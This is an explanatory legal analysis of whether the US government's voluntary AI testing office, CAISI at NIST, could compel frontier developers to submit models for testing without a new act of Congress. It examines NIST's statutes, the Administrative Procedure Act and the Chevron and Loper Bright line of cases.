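# Why a voluntary federal AI institute cannot become a regulator without a new statute

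## What is the federal AI testing institute, and what can it do today?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small US government office that tests advanced artificial intelligence models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. Its staff look mainly for dangers to national security, such as a model's ability to help someone break into computer networks or build a chemical or biological weapon. They mostly test frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time. The American companies that build these models provide them under voluntary agreements.

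Other federal agencies test products and also set the terms on which companies may sell them. Garance Burke of the Associated Press compared CAISI with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). That agency's staff crash cars into walls, publish the results and prescribe national safety standards. CAISI does something like the crash testing but has no comparable standards. In the spring of 2026, officials grew worried about the hacking abilities of Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic. That made it more urgent to know whether the Commerce Department could set such standards on its own or whether Congress would first have to pass a new statute.

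### From Safety Institute to CAISI

The office began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department created in November 2023 at President Biden's direction, according to The Daily Signal, a few days after he signed an executive order on the safe development of AI. The institute made its first testing agreements on 29 August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each company signed a memorandum of understanding, which ordinarily records what the parties intend to do without binding them as a contract would. Under these memoranda, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also research how to measure and reduce risks, and the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements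 to the companies.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, but the institute continued to operate. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Washington AI Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) quotes him that day calling it "a place where people voluntarily go to drive analysis and standards". The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gives its mission as helping industry develop voluntary standards, signing voluntary agreements with developers, evaluating American and foreign models, and looking for back doors in the foreign ones. Lutnick also told CAISI to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. That task fits poorly with becoming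 a regulator, but a mission statement neither creates nor removes legal power, and a later secretary could rewrite this one.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI plan. By November 2026 the office had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. Its testing agreements and the bills about it in Congress predate that change, and CAISI remains the familiar name.

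### What an agreement gives CAISI

CAISI mainly gets access to developers' models. Developers frequently supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, because refusals may hide what a model could do if someone got past them. Evaluators from other parts of government may join in, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from several agencies, regularly gives feedback. The 2026 agreements also allow testing in classified settings. After testing, the government knows more about the model and the company has a list of findings. NIST describes the changes that may follow as "voluntary product improvements".

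A company has no duty to sign an agreement with CAISI, and signing one does not give CAISI the power to hold back a release. NIST's announcements of 2024 and 2026 mention neither a veto nor a penalty for a company that withdraws or ignores a finding. Outsiders also cannot easily check what a company has promised. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the testing, and that they left out some frontier companies.

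The AI news publication Transformer argued in its July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* that nobody in the federal government or at the frontier companies is legally obliged to listen to CAISI. The article's main evidence is from that June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models offline. CAISI seems to have tested the technology only days earlier, and its director held technical meetings with the company, yet CAISI's evaluations apparently had little influence on the decision. Lack of legal power cannot fully explain CAISI's limited influence, because Britain's AI Security Institute has no direct regulatory powers either, yet the safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published for their newest models listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI.

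### Money, staff and standing in 2026

Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year. Transformer counted about $15 million for 2026 by adding half of a $10 million loan that a federal technology fund is paying out over two years. ABC News used the $10 million figure and put CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's, while Transformer used its $15 million figure and put British funding at almost six times CAISI's. Both ratios imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. Transformer also reported that the British institute has more than three times CAISI's staff, but gave no headcount for either. CAISI's team is small but strong, and includes Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research on OpenAI's models.

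Its leadership has been less steady. In April 2026 the White House removed the office's director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. The Washington Post reported that officials acted after realizing that Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The next director, Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, resigned in July. A Commerce spokesperson told *SCOOP* that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would serve as acting head (Mitchell, 2026). The office still had no permanent director in November.

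In May the Commerce Department took down its web page about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, within six days of posting it. Rozen (2026), in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, found that the link was dead on 11 May and later redirected to CAISI's home page. Neither the department nor the White House immediately gave a reason. The agreements seem to have been unaffected, since Transformer's sources said in July that testing was continuing as before.

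Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report that administration officials told CAISI in June to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out a new executive order. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, protested in a letter dated 26 June, arguing that open findings help American researchers and that CAISI's published work on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

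The halt was partial. In July, the British institute and CAISI released a joint study of a Chinese model, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The office's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, also lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model the Chinese company Z.ai released a week after the reported order. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, so CAISI could test it without any company's permission. But CAISI needs the developers' consent to test the most advanced American models.

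More money and a permanent director would make CAISI a better laboratory but would not give it power over a company that refused to cooperate. The events of 2026 show that the office is vulnerable, because Congress has not written its work into a statute and no law obliges the administration to publish CAISI's findings or keep its program going. Bills to put its work into law are before Congress or in draft, and some would also give it more money.

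### Statutes, rules, guidance and executive orders

Whether a company has a legal duty depends on what kind of document the government has issued. A statute is a law that Congress passes and the president signs, or that Congress passes again over a veto. It can put duties on companies directly, or it can give an agency the power to do so, which lawyers call a delegation. For example, a statute can tell an agency to set safety limits for a product and to fine anyone who exceeds them.

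The agency then writes a rule, also called a regulation. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how federal agencies act and how courts review them, an agency usually has to publish a proposal, invite public comments, consider them, and publish a final version with its reasons. The final rule binds companies much as a statute does, but the agency's power to make it comes from Congress. If Congress never delegated that power, a court can set the rule aside, however careful the agency was and however good its reasons were.

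Guidance is an agency's advice or its interpretation of the law. NIST produces a great deal of it. In late 2026, for instance, NIST was inviting comments until February 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using an AI model. The finished document will bind nobody, although the invitation to comment makes the draft look rather like a proposed rule. A developer that measures uplift some other way will have broken no law.

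An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. Officials must follow it if it is lawful. Private companies don't have to, unless the order uses a power over companies that the Constitution or a statute already gives the president. A later president can easily revoke an order, as Trump did with Biden's order on AI.

Trump signed the order behind the pause in publication, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June 2026. Its text appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models, consulting NIST among others. It also requires the cybersecurity agency to issue binding directives on defending civilian federal computer systems.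 Those directives bind government departments, but the order provides only a voluntary framework for AI developers, under which a company can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". A further clause rules out reading that part of the order as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

### A sample rule

Suppose the Commerce Department decided to make this kind of access compulsory. Its rule might require every developer of a frontier model to give CAISI 30 days' access to the model before release or pay a fine. That would be a simple case of mandatory evaluation, meaning testing that a developer must undergo or allow, with a legal penalty for refusing. No agency has proposed this rule, but it makes the vague question about "regulating AI" specific.

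The sample rule is deliberately mild. It would give CAISI no veto, so a developer could release its model on the thirty-first day whatever the testers had found. The rule is close enough to the voluntary framework in Trump's order that a company already taking part might notice little change in its routine. The Congressional Research Service warned that the voluntary version could leave gaps if major developers declined to participate, and closing those gaps is the obvious reason to want a rule.

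Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March and wants to release it on 15 March. Under the voluntary framework, it can choose whether to give the government access and for how long. Under the sample rule, it must give CAISI access at once and wait 30 days, until 31 March, or pay a fine. If it refuses, releases the model on the 15th and is fined, it can go to court and ask which act of Congress allows the Commerce Department to impose this duty and collect this money. The department would have to name a statute, and the judges would have to agree that the statute reaches that far. Arguing that testing is wise, or that several rival companies already allow it, would not be enough. An order from the president to issue the rule would not help either, unless he could point to such a statute.

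### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The claim that the government "can't make AI companies submit to testing" could mean several things, and a good argument for one of them may not support the others.

In its narrowest sense, the claim that CAISI cannot become a regulator without a new statute means that CAISI itself cannot compel a test. The evidence is mostly in the statutes that set out NIST's functions, and the question is whether any of them grants the power to demand access or impose a fine. The department above CAISI made the sample rule for CAISI's benefit, so the same question applies to any other law the department might cite.

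Even if NIST's statutes give it no power to compel a test, another part of the federal government might have that power, because other officials work under other laws. Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick, in a letter of 12 June 2026, ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models and to keep foreign nationals from using them. Congress had passed no new law, and the company disabled access. Stopping a model is different from requiring a test of it, and how much the power to do one implies about the other is open to dispute. The evidence is in the laws on exports, defense and emergencies, and in court decisions on how far officials may stretch them.

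Voluntary testing could become compulsory in practice. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, to support the evaluation of AI when federal agencies buy it. If passing a test became a condition of selling to the government, a developer could still legally refuse but might not be able to afford to. Public promises could have a similar effect, depending on whether anyone checks that companies keep them. In September 2026 Trump asked leading AI companies to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact, but ABC News reported that by early November the administration had not said how it would monitor them.

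## What does NIST's own law let it require?

CAISI has no statute of its own, so any power to compel a test would have to come from the laws Congress wrote for NIST or its parent, the Commerce Department. Those laws let NIST help companies in many ways but compel action in only a few settings, chiefly investigations of collapsed buildings and the security of the government's own computers.

### An agency has only the powers Congress gives it

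The Supreme Court gave a much-quoted statement of this rule in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1986), a dispute about telephone accounting. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates telephone service between states, and the Communications Act of 1934 leaves service within a state to that state's regulators. In 1980 and 1981 the FCC changed its methods for depreciation, which spreads the cost of equipment over its working life and affects the rates customers pay. State regulators asked whether they could keep their own methods when they set local rates. The FCC said in 1982 that they could, but reversed itself in 1983 on the grounds that state methods that let companies recover their investment too slowly would frustrate federal policy.

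The Court ruled against the FCC by five votes to two. Justice William Brennan wrote that the question was where Congress had placed the power to set depreciation methods, not whether the FCC's policy was wise. He wrote that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress confers power on it, and that it "may not confer power upon itself".

The FCC had a harder case than a defender of the sample rule would in one respect, because Congress had expressly denied it jurisdiction over service within a state, whereas NIST's main statutes contain no clause that forbids compulsory AI testing. Brennan also stated the legal rule more broadly than he needed to. But the FCC's statute had a section directing it to prescribe depreciation methods, and the Commerce Department has no comparable section. The FCC still lost, because its section did not clearly reach local rates.

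Congress put the same rule into the Administrative Procedure Act, so it applies however broadly a court reads Brennan's opinion. Under 5 U.S.C. § 558(b), an agency may not impose a sanction or issue a substantive rule, meaning one that changes people's rights or duties, "except within jurisdiction delegated to the agency and as authorized by law". For investigations, section 555(c) bars an agency from issuing or enforcing a "requirement of a report, inspection, or other investigative act or demand" unless the law authorizes it.

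The sample rule would conflict with both sections. Requiring thirty days' access to a model is an investigative demand, the rule that creates the duty is a substantive rule, and the fine is a sanction. The department could not authorize its own demands by rule, because section 558(b) would require a delegation for that rule too.

A company that received an unauthorized demand could refuse and make the government go to court. Under section 555(d), a judge upholds a contested subpoena or similar demand only as far as it accords with law, then orders the company to comply or face contempt. A U.S. Department of Justice report to Congress on administrative subpoenas found that the executive branch has subpoena power because Congress grants it, and that statutes set its scope. The department represents most agencies in court and has little reason to understate their powers.

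### Helping, measuring and commanding

Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards and gave it its present name in 1988. Section 272 of title 15 of the U.S. Code establishes NIST as a "science, engineering, technology, and measurement laboratory" and lists 13 functions and 32 more specific activities. NIST reprinted those two lists when it published a list of its programmatic authorities.

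Many of the verbs in the 45 items describe help. NIST is to assist industry, advise government and industry on technical problems, cooperate with states and foreign laboratories, and support or facilitate voluntary standards. Most of the other verbs, such as develop, determine, study, test, calibrate and publish, describe measurement and research. None of the items has a verb like require, prohibit, license or fine with a company as its object.

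A few of the verbs in NIST's law sound stronger on their own than they do in context. NIST may "certify" only measuring standards, measuring apparatus and reference materials, and its power to "investigate" concerns radiation. It evaluates inventions that inventors and small companies submit to it. Even in weights and measures, its oldest subject, its job is to cooperate with the states in making their laws uniform. The last item on the list lets NIST's director add other activities "similar to those specified", but forcing a company to hand over an unreleased product does not seem similar to any of them.

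CAISI's present work falls well within these lists, which include developing methods for testing "equipment, and systems" and entering into contracts and cooperative research arrangements, both of which need the other party's consent.

Section 278h-1 of title 15 of the U.S. Code, which Congress added on 1 January 2021, deals specifically with AI. It requires NIST to "advance" collaborative frameworks and standards for AI and "support" the development of others. The director may support research, best practices and voluntary standards on matters including the safety and robustness of AI systems, auditing mechanisms, and benchmarks for "safety assurance". A paragraph from August 2022 comes closest to describing what CAISI does. It lets the director set up testbeds, in coordination with the private sector and universities, to examine weaknesses that could make an AI system fail or leave it open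 to attack, but it does not require anyone to submit a model for testing. The section does not mention CAISI, which the department created more than a year later.

Congress told NIST to write guidance on "voluntary data sharing arrangements" between companies and the government for AI research, including partnership models that would give each party an incentive to share. NIST would have less need for incentives if it could order companies to share.

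In the same section, Congress told NIST to develop "a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems", with common definitions and methods for judging how trustworthy a system is and reducing its risks. The framework, published in 2023, is NIST's best-known work on AI. Any developer may ignore it, and apparently so may federal agencies. A 2026 U.S. House bill from Representative Ted Lieu, *To require Federal agencies to use the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, would have little purpose if agencies already had to use it. Where the framework has legal effect, that effect comes from other lawmakers. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* describes how state legislatures point developers towards it in their own laws.

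Congress also told NIST that the AI framework must not "prescribe or otherwise require" the use of specific information or communications technology products. This does not authorize NIST to impose other requirements, because the prohibition only limits the content of a document that companies are free to ignore. The contrary argument, that Congress allowed whatever it did not prohibit, has some textual support. For NIST's cybersecurity framework, Congress also barred NIST from requiring specific solutions or requiring that a product "be designed, developed, or manufactured in a particular manner", and it left both prohibitions out of the AI provision. That omission gives NIST more freedom in what it recommends, but it does not make the recommendations binding, because section 558(b) requires a delegation of authority, not just the absence of a prohibition.

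### What NIST may do with what companies tell it

The cybersecurity framework also shows how Congress expected NIST to get its information. NIST develops the framework with the companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems, and those companies may have to describe their own weaknesses to be of any use. Section 272(e)(2) of the U.S. Code therefore bars federal, state, tribal and local agencies from using information that a company gave NIST for this purpose "to regulate the activity of any entity". Companies must still report the same facts to a regulator if another law requires it.

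Congress added this protection in a 2014 cybersecurity act and attached a broader disclaimer to the chapter that the act created. The disclaimer, headed *No regulatory authority* in the U.S. Code, provides that nothing in that chapter gives regulatory authority to any agency at any level of government. Legislators evidently wanted to keep a voluntary framework from growing into regulation.

The limit on using information applies only to the cybersecurity framework, and the AI provision has no equivalent. A developer that gives CAISI a model for testing therefore has to rely for protection on its agreement and on general laws about confidential information. A regulatory agency might be able to act on what CAISI learned, which may make developers hesitate to volunteer.

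### The sample rule, power by power

For the sample rule to work, the Commerce Department must be able to demand an unreleased model, set terms that every developer has to follow, decide whether a developer has met them, and fine any developer that has not. NIST's statutes contain something close to each of these powers.

| Power the sample rule needs | Nearest provision for NIST | What that provision gives |
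|---|---|---|
| Demand an unreleased model | Contracts and research arrangements; AI testbeds | Access, if the developer agrees |
| Set binding terms, such as the 30 days | Voluntary AI framework and voluntary standards | Advice that a developer may ignore |
| Decide whether a developer has complied | Evaluating and publishing technical data | Findings with no legal effect |
| Fine a developer | Fees for NIST's services | Payment from people who use the services |

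Publishing is the most useful of these powers. Under section 272(c), NIST may publish data from its work when the data matter to industry or the general public and are not available elsewhere. A developer could lose customers over a bad result from a government laboratory, and might fix a model to avoid one. But NIST needs access to the model first, and the June 2026 pause showed that the administration can tell CAISI to stop publishing.

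NIST's statutes give it the least support for imposing fines. The section headings in its chapter of the U.S. Code include service charges, cost recovery and user fees, but none refers to penalties. One heading includes the word "compliance", but it concerns government contractors and the security of the internet-connected devices that federal agencies use.

If the department dropped the fine to make the rule easier to defend, section 555(c) would still apply, because the department would still be making a demand. It would also have no way to deal with a developer that ignored the demand. The result would be close to the government's existing voluntary framework.

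Mark and Scher (2025) reached the same conclusion about NIST in *Governing AI R&D*. They found that its founding statute repeatedly gives it broad authority over technology standards and voluntary commitments, but no authority to enforce the standards or penalize anyone who departs from them. They describe government approval of models before release as sound policy, so they would have had reason to welcome an existing power if they had found one. Their scheme is much heavier than the sample rule, since a regulator could refuse to approve a model. But their point about NIST applies to the lighter rule too, because it also depends on enforcement and a penalty.

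### Could the Commerce Secretary fill the gap?

NIST's functions legally belong to the Secretary of Commerce, who acts through NIST's director. So the department's lawyers might look beyond the lists of activities to the secretary's general powers, where they would find three passages they could use.

The department's best textual support for compulsory testing is section 272(b), which authorizes the secretary to take "all actions necessary and appropriate to accomplish the purposes of this chapter". One of those purposes mentions public safety, and the word "including" before the list of functions suggests that the list is not complete. The department could argue that dangerous AI models threaten public safety, that voluntary testing leaves gaps when a developer declines, and that compulsory testing is therefore necessary and appropriate.

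The step about purposes is weak. In section 271 of title 15 of the U.S. Code, Congress gave NIST the job of providing measurements, calibrations and quality assurance techniques that "underpin" commerce, technological progress and public safety, but not the job of keeping the public safe. NIST's other purposes are to assist private initiatives, advance cooperative research, and promote shared risks and pooled skills. An action is necessary and appropriate only if it serves these purposes. Hiring evaluators, buying computing power and signing agreements with developers all do. Punishing a developer for refusing to cooperate is hard to justify as a way to promote cooperation.

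Section 277 directs the secretary to make regulations about the payment of fees, the tolerances for standards that people submit for checking, the sealing of standards, the handling of money, and "such other matters as he may deem necessary for carrying this chapter into effect" (U.S. Code, 2024). The provision dates from 1901, when the bureau was still part of the Treasury. Read alone, the quoted phrase seems to leave everything to the secretary's judgment.

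The phrase is at the end of a list, however, and courts usually read general words at the end of a list in light of the specific items before them. The specific items here are housekeeping rules for a laboratory, and they apply to people who have chosen to bring it something to check. The regulations must also carry "this chapter" into effect, so a regulation can require testing only if another section creates a duty to undergo it. Section 277 also attaches no penalty to breaking a regulation, so even under a generous reading the sample rule could not impose its fine.

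The Commerce Department's own founding law is broader and even less help. Section 1512 of title 15 of the U.S. Code (2022) gives the department the duty to "foster, promote, and develop" commerce and industry, along with "such other powers and duties as may be prescribed by law". The department therefore needs another statute for anything beyond promoting business. It has others, including the one it used against Anthropic in June 2026, but those concern exports and have nothing to do with NIST's mission.

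### Compulsory powers that Congress did write

NIST has a power to compel private people under the National Construction Safety Team Act, which Congress passed on 1 October 2002, a year after the World Trade Center towers fell. The Act lets NIST's director send a team to investigate a building failure. At least one member must come from NIST, and the rest may come from companies, universities, professional bodies or state and local government.

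Under section 7303 of title 15 of the U.S. Code, team members who show their credentials and a written notice may enter the property where the failure happened. They may inspect design, construction and maintenance records during reasonable hours, test the building's components, and remove records and components. Their investigation has priority over civil lawsuits and most other federal investigations. It gives way to the National Transportation Safety Board, and to law enforcement if the Attorney General finds signs of a crime.

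If someone withholds evidence, section 7304 lets the director subpoena it from anywhere in the United States. Only the director may sign the subpoena. If the person disobeys it, the Attorney General may bring a civil action in a federal district court, and the court may punish disobedience of its own order as contempt.

The act provides almost exactly what the sample rule lacks: a right to inspect and test, a named official who can demand evidence, and a court to enforce the demand. But it covers only building failures. If a data center collapsed and killed a large number of people, NIST could send a team and subpoena the drawings, but it could not demand the AI model that had been running on the servers, because the model has no bearing on the collapse.

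Even here, Congress did not make NIST a regulator. The act's section on how to interpret it, *Construction* (2002) in the U.S. Code, states that nothing in the act gives NIST authority "to require the adoption of building standards, codes, or practices". NIST can find out why a building fell and recommend a better way to build, but it cannot make any builder follow the recommendation. The sample rule would also go beyond the act by having CAISI test a model before release, when nothing has yet gone wrong.

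NIST's other compulsory power is over the rest of the federal government. Under section 278g-3 of title 15 of the U.S. Code, NIST writes security standards for federal computer systems and submits them to the Secretary of Commerce with advice on how far to make them "compulsory and binding". Section 11331 of title 40 requires the secretary to prescribe standards for federal information systems, except national security systems, and to make them binding to the extent the secretary finds necessary. The secretary does this subject to the president's direction and in coordination with the White House budget office. An agency may adopt stricter standards for its own systems but not looser ones.

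In one field, federal computer security, the Commerce Secretary can make a NIST document legally binding without a new act of Congress. The secretary could conceivably use this power to set security standards for the AI models that agencies run on their systems. Those standards would bind the agencies, but a developer that sold nothing to the government could disregard them. They also cannot require "specific technological solutions or products."

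### Why the express powers weaken an implied one

These grants suggest that NIST's general provisions do not include a power to compel AI testing. NIST already had wide authority to study buildings before 2002. Its listed activities included determining the properties of building materials, and its chapter already had a section on structural failures. If the secretary's authority to take "all actions necessary and appropriate" had covered entering private property and demanding records, Congress would not have needed to write those powers into a new act, with rules about credentials, notice and who may sign a subpoena. It would make little sense to read the same general words as letting NIST demand access to a frontier model.

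Congress changed all three of these parts of NIST's work in a single law, the CHIPS and Science Act of 9 August 2022. It amended the construction safety provisions, added the testbeds to the AI provision and, as a note in the U.S. Code records, rewrote the section on federal information systems so that the Commerce Secretary prescribes the standards. The legislators therefore had two examples of compulsory powers in front of them, subpoenas for construction safety and binding standards for federal information systems, but for AI they wrote that the director "may establish testbeds".

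This kind of inference is evidence but not proof. Congress sometimes spells out a power that an agency already has, just to prevent lawsuits, and a law about collapsed buildings cannot prove what legislators thought about AI. Few of them in 2022 would have been thinking about models that could break into computer networks. The Commerce Department could argue that section 272(b) is at least unclear and that the department's reading deserves some respect. Until 2024, courts gave considerable deference to such arguments from agencies.

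## What did the end of Chevron deference change?

For forty years, under a rule called Chevron deference, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute about its own powers, even if another reading was better. The Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), months after the Commerce Department created CAISI's predecessor in November 2023. But the department's best arguments for regulatory power under NIST's statutes would probably have failed under the old rule too.

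### How Chevron worked

The doctrine takes its name from *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, a 1984 case about air pollution. The Clean Air Act applied to each "stationary source" of pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let states treat all the polluting equipment in a plant as one source. An environmental group challenged that reading of the law.

The justices set out two steps for such disputes. A judge first asked whether Congress had directly answered the question. If it had, that answer bound both the agency and the court. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to uphold any permissible reading by the agency, even if the judge would have read the words differently. The EPA won at the second step. The Court later explained the rule as a presumption that when Congress left an ambiguity in a statute an agency was to carry out, it wanted the agency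 to resolve it.

That presumption makes little sense for an agency with no power to make law, and the Court limited it accordingly in *United States v. Mead* (2001). The Customs Service had let a company import day planners duty-free for several years, then decided in a letter that they were bound diaries subject to a 4 percent tariff. Its 46 offices were issuing 10,000 to 15,000 such letters a year. The Court refused to give the letter Chevron deference. It reserved that deference for cases where Congress had given the agency power to make rules with the force of law and the agency had used that power to adopt its interpretation.

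A court could still give the letter a weaker kind of respect under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944). The judge would weigh how thorough, well reasoned and consistent the agency's view is, and follow it only if it is persuasive.

### The herring boats

The agency on the losing side of *Loper Bright*, the National Marine Fisheries Service, is part of the Commerce Department, as is NIST. It administers the Magnuson-Stevens Act of 1976, which governs fishing in federal waters. Under the Act, the plan for a fishery may require boats to carry observers who collect data. Congress specified who pays for the observers on foreign vessels, in certain quota programs and in the North Pacific, and it capped the fees in the last two at 2 or 3 percent of the value of the catch. It did not specify who pays on Atlantic herring boats.

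In 2020 the service issued a rule that aimed to put observers on half the trips by certain herring boats. If the service wanted an observer on a trip and did not supply one at government expense, the owner had to hire one. The service estimated the cost at up to $710 a day, which could cut an owner's annual returns by as much as 20 percent.

Two groups of fishing businesses sued, and both lost on appeal. A divided panel of the D.C. Circuit found "some question" about what Congress had intended and deferred to the service. The First Circuit also upheld the rule, without explaining which of Chevron's steps it relied on. The Supreme Court then agreed to consider only whether to keep Chevron.

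Six justices voted to overrule Chevron. Chief Justice John Roberts based the decision on section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which requires a reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law". The section also requires judges to defer to an agency's policy choices and, in formal proceedings, its findings of fact, but it does not require them to defer to the agency's interpretation of statutes. Judges must therefore find the best reading themselves. Roberts wrote of an agency's interpretation that "if it is not the best, it is not permissible".

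He also rejected Chevron's presumption that Congress wants agencies to resolve ambiguities in the statutes they administer. A statute may be ambiguous because Congress never considered the question or could not agree on an answer, and neither shows that it wanted an agency to decide. He added that deference is perhaps least appropriate when the ambiguity concerns the agency's own power. In dissent, Justice Elena Kagan defended the presumption, partly because agencies know their subjects and filling gaps in a statute often involves policy choices.

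Judges may still give an agency's reading of a law *Skidmore* respect, especially when the agency adopted that reading soon after Congress passed the law and has kept it since. Congress can still give an agency discretion, by telling it to define a term or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The court then decides how far the discretion extends and checks that the agency reasoned properly within it. The Supreme Court also left in place its earlier decisions upholding particular agency actions under Chevron.

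### What happened to the monitor rule

The justices sent both cases back without deciding whether the herring rule was lawful. Judge William E. Smith, who had relied on Chevron to uphold the rule in 2021, upheld it again without deference on 15 July 2025 in *Relentless Inc. v. U.S. Department of Commerce*.

Smith started from the clause that allows plans to require observers and the usual practice that businesses pay to comply with valid regulations. He then turned to a catch-all clause that lets plans include other measures and requirements "necessary and appropriate" for managing the fishery. He concluded that Congress had expressly given the service broad discretion. The Act also allows penalties for owners who do not make required payments for observers, which would be odd if Congress had expected no owner to pay.

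A government lawyer defending the sample rule would want to cite this decision. Both rules make a private business admit an outsider who gathers information for the Commerce Department. The laws behind both rules also use the phrase "necessary and appropriate," which appears in section 272(b) of NIST's law. *Loper Bright* itself lists "appropriate" among the words that can give an agency flexibility.

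A judge could agree with everything Smith wrote and still strike down the sample rule, because the statutes differ. The fishermen in Smith's court did not dispute that the service could put observers on their boats, since Congress had written that power into the Act. They objected to paying for them. NIST's statutes contain no duty to admit testers, so an AI developer could object to the testers themselves. The catch-all clause for fisheries also covers "requirements" and "restrictions", in a law that already limits catches and punishes violations, while NIST's covers "actions" that serve the purposes of a measurement laboratory.

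However, Smith's decision weakens one argument against the rule. The fishermen argued that because Congress had provided for industry-paid observers elsewhere in the Act, it had withheld the power for herring. The same reasoning would treat NIST's express subpoena power over building collapses as a sign that Congress withheld that power elsewhere. Judge Justin Walker had accepted the fishermen's argument in his D.C. Circuit dissent, but Smith rejected it because of the catch-all clause and the penalty. NIST's law has no comparable penalty, but the government could still ask a court to discount the inference.

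Smith's ruling does not bind other courts, and it could be overturned on appeal. The New Civil Liberties Alliance, which represents the losing fishermen, announced their appeal in *NCLA Asks First Circuit to Reel in Illegal Fishery Monitoring Rule* (2025). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Relentless Inc. v. Department of Commerce* (2026), lists the case as pending. In a brief supporting the fishermen, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2026), a free-market advocacy group, argued that the power to place monitors on a vessel does not include the power to make the crew pay the monitors' salaries.

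The other case was still open in the D.C. Circuit in May 2026, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Update from Loper Bright* (2026), by the fishermen's lead lawyer, Ryan Mulvey. The government was arguing there that the power to require observers includes the power to decide how to fund them.

By then the government no longer wanted the rule. Saving Seafood (2026), a fishing-industry news site, quoted a letter of 1 May in which the head of the fisheries service called the herring monitoring requirements "unused provisions" that were not achieving their goals. Mulvey noted that the letter did not mention the end of Chevron. It cited President Trump's order on seafood competitiveness instead. The New England Fishery Management Council (2026), which would have to revise the plan, put the request on its June agenda. If the rule is removed, the appeals courts may never decide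 whether it was lawful.

### The sample rule before and after 2024

Suppose the Commerce Department had issued the sample rule in 2023, after the usual notice and public comment. A developer refuses the 30 days of access, releases its model on 15 March, is fined for the release, and sues the department.

To get *Chevron* deference, the department would first have had to satisfy *Mead*. A CAISI guidance document announcing that developers must submit their models would have failed immediately, as the customs letter in *Mead* did. A formal rule would have done better because it would have gone through a rulemaking process, but the department would still have had to show that Congress gave it power to make binding rules on this subject. The only possible source of that power was the general rulemaking clause in section 277 of NIST's chapter of the U.S. Code, which would have been enough for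 a rule about laboratory fees but probably not for one requiring developers to submit their models.

If the judge had let the department past that point, the next stage would have been Chevron's first step, in which the judge would have read the whole statute before calling any part of it ambiguous. The statute's emphasis on help and voluntary standards would have counted against the department, as would the APA's ban on unauthorized investigative demands. The department's reading of that ban would have received no Chevron deference, because courts deferred only to an agency's reading of a statute it administered, and the Commerce Department does not administer the APA.

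A judge would have reached Chevron's second step only after finding the law still unclear. The department would then have had to argue that "all actions necessary and appropriate" to assist industry could reasonably include fining a company that declines assistance. The FCC had a stronger statute and still lost its telephone depreciation case in 1986, two years after Chevron.

Today the judge would ask only whether the best reading of NIST's law authorizes the rule. The department could ask for *Skidmore* respect, but its record on consistency would be poor because the government has called the testing program voluntary under two presidents. CAISI's expertise would help with factual matters, such as how long testers need to find a dangerous ability, but it would not help a judge decide whether Congress had allowed the department to demand the model.

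### Could deference have saved the rule?

The best argument that a voluntary federal AI institute could become a regulator without a new statute comes from the Supreme Court's *City of Arlington v. Federal Communications Commission* (2013). Congress had required local governments to act on applications for wireless antennas "within a reasonable period of time". In 2009 the FCC declared that this normally meant 90 days for adding an antenna to an existing tower and 150 days for other applications. Two Texas cities objected that the FCC had no authority to interpret that provision.

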